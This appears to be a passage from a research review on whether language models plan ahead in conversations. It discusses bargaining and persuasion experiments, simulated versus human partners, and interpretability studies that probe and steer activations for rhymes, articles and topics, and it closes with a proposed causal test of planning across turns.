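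The main bargaining task shows the same pattern on a broader sample. Compared with ordinary reasoning, the tool interface lowered opening offers by 3.7% of the listing price. The buyer then conceded more, but the final price was still lower by about 2% of the listing price. This analysis excluded assignments where negotiations sometimes failed or had no clear opening offer, leaving 30 of the 200 assignments for Qwen and 101 for DeepSeek.

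Opening low is also common advice for buyers, so a model could do it out of habit without considering the seller's later replies. The models' written reasoning doesn't settle this, because in the examples the researchers reviewed, the models mentioned room for bargaining with both ordinary reasoning and the tool interface, but their opening prices differed between the two.

The donation task had the opposite pattern. A conversation ended as soon as the partner chose an amount, so a small sum that the model suggested as a starting point could become the final donation. With ordinary reasoning, Qwen started by suggesting less than a dollar to some partners to whom it didn't suggest so little with the tool interface. It raised an average of $0.21 more from these partners when it used the tool interface. A model that always started small would have done badly here. But asking for a large donation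 and offering a low price both follow the simple rule of opening in your own favour, so this result doesn't rule out habit either.

Adapting to what the partner says is harder to explain as a fixed opening habit. In three emotional-support scenarios, the model sometimes asked for a specific detail and used the answer to give concrete help in its next reply. It did this in 7 of 18 conversations with the tool interface, none with ordinary reasoning and one without reasoning. In one case, it learned that a job seeker had no experience in graphic design and suggested ways to build a portfolio. These were again the scenarios with the most consistent gains, out of 331. The sequence also spans only three turns, and a model could ask a sensible question without having decided how to use the answer.

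### Do separate planners still help?

Blender needed outside help to reach its targets, but a recent model may not. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, compared plain GPT-5.5 with six methods that add a planning step, such as choosing a strategy or consulting a simulated expert before each reply. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Plain GPT-5.5 | Best of six planning methods | Worst of six planning methods |
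|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.601 | 0.632 | 0.473 |
| Donations | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| Bargaining | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.433 |

With 100 test conversations per task, the small gains could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 may already do whatever useful planning these methods add, or the methods may add little. A version without the goal would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

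Training a smaller model on the outcomes of whole conversations was more effective. Ma and colleagues saved a simulated conversation partway through, had the model try different strategies and wordings from that point, and continued each version to the end. They credited each choice based on the final results, which rewards replies that lead to a better outcome later. After learning from example dialogues, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.440 on bargaining, and the new training raised this to 0.491, about level with GPT-5.5.

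The model was trained and tested with the same simulated partner, though, so it may have learned that partner's quirks. Human raters who compared its conversations with plain GPT-5.5's found it more persuasive but less natural on both the bargaining and donation tasks. This resembles the trade-off that Kishinami and colleagues found, although the trained model is smaller than GPT-5.5 and might have sounded less natural even without the training.

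In Chen and colleagues' study, the tool interface made the models sound slightly less natural. In emotional support, an automatic scorer rated how human each model seemed on a scale from 0 to 4, and the interface lowered the score from 2.70 to 2.63 for Qwen and from 2.75 to 2.69 for DeepSeek.

### Simulated partners and real people

A simulated partner may be easier to steer than a person. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that language models playing users tend to behave like assistants. The researchers told a simulator to reveal its goal gradually, but it often revealed everything in its first message. When they adjusted its internal activity to make it act more like a user, its score for pacing rose from 1.30 to 3.08. If a partner volunteers all the relevant facts, much of the need for careful questions disappears. Ma and colleagues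 also cite work in which simulated partners agreed too readily or refused whatever the other side said.

Experiments with people are rarer. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people talked aloud with GPT-4o about a contested political or social topic. The researchers gave the model a stance to promote in some conversations but not in others, a comparison the negotiation studies lack. People's opinions moved towards the assigned stance, although one stance was more effective than the other. This is good evidence that a goal in the prompt can affect the outcome of a conversation with a real person. It is weaker evidence of planning, because a model could change someone's mind by making the best argument it can at each turn.

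People can also influence the chatbot. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes a study with 266 participants and discussions of 50 controversial topics. The participants' opinions hardly changed, while the chatbot's answers moved more and ended up closer to the person's view. A model that moves towards its partner's position is responding to the conversation more than leading it.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) looked for steering in people's everyday conversations with ChatGPT. It classified 57.1% of turns as containing no attempt to steer, 24.6% as failed attempts and 18.3% as successful ones, so about 43% of attempts succeeded. The share of people whom ChatGPT steered at least once rose after GPT-4o's release. However, an attempt counts as successful if the person followed the model's suggestion. If ChatGPT offers to turn a list into a table and the user accepts, that could count as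 steering even though it involves planning only one turn ahead.

### Taking the initiative without a goal

Apart from the everyday ChatGPT conversations, most of this evidence concerns goals that researchers chose. Small talk usually has no assigned goal, and much less research covers what chat models do without one. *ProactBench* (2026) points out that even multi-turn tests mostly score the answer to an explicit request at each turn.

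Much of the work on unprompted initiative is about when to speak. *DiscussLLM* (2025) describes language models as "overwhelmingly reactive" and trains one to decide, at each turn of a human conversation, whether to stay silent or step in. *Proactive AI* (2026) adds a component that gives a chat model extra chances to speak, so it can return to an unresolved topic or start a new exchange after both sides have said goodbye. Because the component creates these chances, a new topic after a goodbye doesn't mean the model had been planning to raise it.

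Other work tests whether assistants anticipate what a user will need. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) tested 23 combinations of models and supporting software in multi-day simulations and found shortcomings in their initiative. But an assistant always has the goal of being useful. A chit-chat model that asks about a job interview mentioned earlier may be showing the same helpfulness, or it may be picking up an unfinished topic from the conversation history.

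Researchers have also let models talk or act without a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found three patterns of behaviour that recurred across models and runs. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models continued from a single opening sentence without further instructions, and many of their conversations became repetitive. Once the repetition began, each model kept producing text similar to what it had just received. A limit of 50 tokens per reply often cut sentences short and may have contributed to the repetition.

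A reactive system can also produce such regular endings, though they could look like goals to someone reading the transcripts. If each reply is slightly more repetitive than the last, the conversation ends in repetition without either model aiming for it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found something similar in 20-turn debates. Each model's debates with itself tended to end in a characteristic state. When two different models debated, they moved each other away from these states, and some models had a stronger influence than others.

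Suppose a model keeps bringing a chat round to travel. To test whether it is planning or only drifting, its partner could change the subject whenever the chat approaches travel. A drifting model would follow the new subject, but a planning model should try another way back to travel. A strong habit of talking about travel could also make the model return to it, so the researcher would still have to look inside the network for a representation of the later topic.

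## Do models hold plans internally that reach beyond the current reply?

When a chat model keeps returning to travel, researchers can look for signs of a plan, rather than just a habit, in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A model is a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token.

Researchers study activations in two main ways. They can train a probe, a small predictor that reads something from the activations, such as the topic of a later sentence, without affecting the model. They can also intervene by changing the activations while the model is running and observing how its output changes. If a probe can read "travel" from the activations before a reply, the activations contain that information. If replacing "travel" with "cooking" in the activations then makes the conversation turn to cooking, that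 is evidence that the model uses the information.

### Predicting a response before it begins

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, used probes to predict features of a whole response from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with the base versions from before chat training. The probes predicted six things:

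- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes did better than chance on all six, and they still worked, though less accurately, on prompts from a different dataset. They also predicted response length much better than the models did when prompted to estimate it.

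Dong and colleagues call this planning, but they leave open whether the activations influence the response. Some of these features may follow from the prompt alone. A person could guess that a question about why oceans matter will get a longer answer than one about a capital city. A model may also work out the answer to a multiple-choice question while reading it, without planning the explanation that comes before the answer.

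A later experiment suggests that much of the readable information is of this kind. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained predictors on up to 500,000 prompts to forecast a model's average activations over the answer it was about to write. Predictors that used the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5, forecast those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as predictors that used the answering model's own. Since Qwen2.5 can't contain a plan that Gemma 4 is about to carry out, much of what the predictors use must be information about the prompt that different models extract in similar ways.

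### Two conditions for planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that predicting a model's later output is not enough to show planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model only has to add 2 each time. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

They therefore propose two conditions. The first, which they call forward planning, is that the model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept. The second, which they call backward planning, is that the same representation must also cause the model to write text that leads up to that word or concept.

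Their example of the difference is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin." A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin". This meets the first condition. But the model would probably write "is" whatever the capital was, so the example doesn't meet the second.

Suppose that, in the invented conversation about the kitchen, a model represents travel before it replies to the remark about painting. It meets the first condition if removing that representation makes the conversation less likely to reach travel, and the second if the removal also makes the model less likely to suggest time off.

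Hanna and Ameisen applied the causal test to Dong and colleagues' story task, in which the model reads the first sentence of a story and adds a sentence that introduces an animal. On the model that both studies used, their probes predicted the animal about as well as the original probes did. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations at the last token of one prompt, at every layer, into the other prompt. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the first prompt's animal. It switched less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change.

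The text before the animal didn't prepare for it either. In "a small, curious fox", the adjectives would suit many other animals. The result shows that a model may make little use of information that a probe can read easily. It doesn't rule out a plan spread over several tokens, because the intervention changed only the last token and the model could still attend to the rest of the prompt.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

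The main experiment examined the internals of five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. It used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose the right article. Of the 458 nouns in the test, 105 needed "an".

All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", doing so in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models always chose "a". Even the small models often supplied the expected noun when given the correct article, so vocabulary doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

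Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to see how the models made the choice. Transcoders are additional networks that break down part of a model's activity into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that promoted "an".

The researchers then switched off the features for the expected noun in cases the models had got right, which made "an" less likely. In cases the models had got wrong, increasing these features to five times their normal strength made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have part of the mechanism even though they often fail. Increasing random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models choose "a"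 by default.

The choice between "is" and "are" gave similar results, but the choice between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" did not. The models chose "la" correctly at most 60% of the time, and the interventions had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan for one task at a time, starting with those common in their training data. A model that prepares for a noun may therefore lack a general planning ability it could use in a conversation.

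The English results are good evidence for both conditions, but only over a very short distance, since the noun comes directly after the article.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance, because the rhyming word comes at the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models a first line and had them write the second. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

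In a test for backward planning, the model filled in the missing last word of the second line while still being steered towards the new rhyme. It was about as likely to produce that rhyme after the original line as after one it had written under steering, so the steered line hadn't done more to prepare for the new rhyme. The models usually began the second line with little planning and used the first line's rhyme sound only near the end of the second. In a few cases, the larger models did prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

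Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned across a whole line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues describe its best-known example in *What's the Plan?* (2026). After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the last word, so the example meets both conditions.

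In 25 randomly selected poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they had found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Maar and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't repeat the experiments, because Claude's weights aren't public.

They therefore tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme sound, did the same for another sound, and used the difference between the averages to steer the model from one sound to the other. This changed the rhyme in all the models, but less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming.

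Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the first line as well as the last word of the second. A model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every" and have to complete it. If the line leads up to the intended rhyme, the model should often produce a word with that sound even without the first line. Every model did this more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. The researchers conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan.

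The two studies tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line made the new rhyme more likely while they were still steering the model towards that rhyme. Strong steering could produce the rhyme after either the steered or the unsteered line, hiding a small difference between them. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line made its rhyme more likely than chance, which a few words near the end could do. In their examples, steering changed "every trick" to "sun and rain" and "in vain" to "quite sick". Both results are consistent with models preparing for a rhyme mostly in the last few words of the line.

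### Planning ahead or looking back?

For most of the 23 models, steering was clearly effective only at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Changing the activations there is similar to changing the word itself, so the model might refer back to the altered word when it produces the rhyme, without having planned it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this by swapping in activations from a line with a different rhyme, either at its last word or at the line break that follows. The table shows how often the second line then took the new rhyme:

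| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all four models, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information there. The others relied on the rhyme word throughout. With only five pairs of lines, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is very large.

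Ma and Rui also ran their probes on ordinary text, where the probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models may still hold information about the general topic, but this result suggests that they don't routinely choose exact words that far in advance.

A chat model could likewise keep a conversation on course just by using earlier turns. If the user mentioned a holiday ten turns ago, the model can return to it without having represented it as a goal in the meantime. A probe that decodes "holiday" before each reply might only be detecting information from that earlier turn.

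### Plans that change as the model writes

An early plan may also not last. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write lists of 60 guesses at the heights of randomly chosen people. They used regression to predict later numbers from the models' activations. The predictions were much worse for numbers further ahead. But predictions eight tokens ahead, or about three numbers, improved as the list grew longer. Late in the list, they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

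Their explanation is that a human-written prompt leaves the model uncertain about what to produce, so its plan shifts at first. The plan settles as more of the model's own text accumulates and the context becomes more familiar. In a second experiment, the models continued a list of random numbers. When the true average was 50, Llama's first number averaged 43.7. It averaged 49.2 when Llama continued a list it had written itself.

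If this explanation is right, a model would have difficulty keeping a plan during a conversation, because every new message from a person could make it uncertain again. But the experiments don't show that the models had plans. Yan and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so the objection about 0, 2, 4, 6 applies. If a list becomes repetitive, its later numbers become easier to predict without planning.

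### What changes when someone else speaks

In all of these experiments, the model writes every word between the supposed plan and its outcome. In a conversation, the other person writes about half of those words, so a plan to steer the conversation to travel has to still work after a reply such as "We can't afford to go anywhere this year."

A language model could carry a plan from one reply to the next, because when it writes a turn it can draw on the activations from every earlier turn, including any plan it formed before its last reply. (Software may delete written reasoning between turns.) But ordinary training may not encourage a model to make such plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on finished text reduces the pressure to plan, because the text supplies the right words even when the model has failed to prepare for them. A conversation transcript supplies all the later turns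 in the same way. Training a model on the outcomes of its own conversations puts more pressure on it to plan, but there appears to be no study of whether this produces internal plans that last for several turns.

There also appears to be no published test of whether a model's representation of a later turn affects the turns leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier probes of language models, which targeted tokens a few positions ahead or the topic of the next paragraph. The researchers chose each distance in advance, so the results don't show how far ahead a model would plan by itself. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that probes gave no stable signal about long-range structure in its experiments, even within one text.

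Some researchers have used probes on conversations, but not to look for plans. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses them to track the current state of a conversation, including when a person becomes persuaded, that person's personality, and the persuader's strategy. *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) trains probes to forecast when a spoken dialogue model or its partner will start or stop talking, which concerns the timing of later turns and not their content.

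### Predicting the user's next message

A model that plans across turns would need some expectation of how its partner will respond. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested for this by having 11 models answer a question and then write the user's next message. When the models always chose the most probable token, most of them rarely wrote a message that reacted to the answer and often repeated the original question instead.

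How often the models wrote a genuine follow-up had little to do with how well they solved the tasks. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of school maths problems but almost never wrote a genuine follow-up to them. Sampling more randomly raised the 27-billion-parameter version's rate from 0% to 22%, so it could sometimes write follow-ups even though its most probable output contained none.

These results are weak evidence about planning. Someone who has just received the right answer to a maths problem may have nothing to add, and a model could predict a reaction without being good at writing it in the user's voice. A more interesting result is that Shekkizhar and colleagues increased follow-ups in a 2-billion-parameter model with the CollabLLM method, which rewards replies for their effect on later turns. They didn't train the model to write users' messages, so this training may have changed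 its predictions of what users would say.

In *OnePred*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, predicting a user's next query to an assistant. They removed conversations in which the next query would have been unpredictable, such as those with sudden changes of topic, so the scores can't be used to judge how predictable conversations are in general. On the rest, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 45.3 with the full history and 43.2 with only the latest exchange. Most of what it could predict evidently came from that exchange.

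A model that can predict a user's message may not use that prediction when it writes its own reply. To show that it does, a researcher would have to change the prediction inside the model and see whether the reply changed.

### A causal test across turns

A test of planning across turns could adapt the method that Maar and colleagues used for rhymes. It would be easiest to start with goals that the researcher supplies, because then it is clear what the plan should be about:

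1. Give a chat model many conversation openings, once with the goal of reaching travel and once with the goal of reaching cooking. Record its activations just before its first reply, and use the average difference to find what distinguishes the two goals.
2. Remove the goals from the prompt. On new openings, check whether the same pattern in the activations predicts which topic the conversation reaches several turns later.
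3. Shift the pattern from travel to cooking before the first reply, and have the model continue the conversation with a partner who doesn't know about the change.

For the first condition, the shift should make more conversations reach cooking several turns later. For the second, it should change the model's earlier replies in a way that helps lead the conversation to cooking. In the kitchen example, the model might joke about living on takeaways instead of suggesting time off. An unaltered copy of the model could then take over, as in the two-goal test, to show whether these replies made cooking more likely.

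The problem is that strengthening a representation of cooking might make the model talk about cooking immediately. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features involved in planning a word seemed to represent that word in general, not only when the model was planning to say it. The researcher should therefore count conversations that turn to cooking immediately as a separate group. A random change of the same size would show how much any disturbance affects the conversation.

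A further comparison could show whether the plan lasts until the next turn. The researcher would use the same first reply and the same answer from the partner in both versions, but keep the altered activations in only one. Because the words are identical, any consistent difference in the model's second reply would have to come from the activations. An unhelpful answer from the partner, such as "We're eating out all week", would make the test stricter.

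The test would need many conversations because partners' replies vary. If 10% of conversations normally reached the topic of cooking and the intervention raised this to 20%, the researcher would need about 200 independent conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researcher would need more if many of the conversations shared an opening.

Removing a representation is a more informative test of whether a chat model plans unprompted than adding one, because adding one amounts to giving the model a goal. Suppose a model has no goal in its prompt, and suppressing its representation of travel makes it less likely both to suggest time off in its current reply and to reach the topic of travel several turns later. This would show that the model was already using that representation to guide the conversation.
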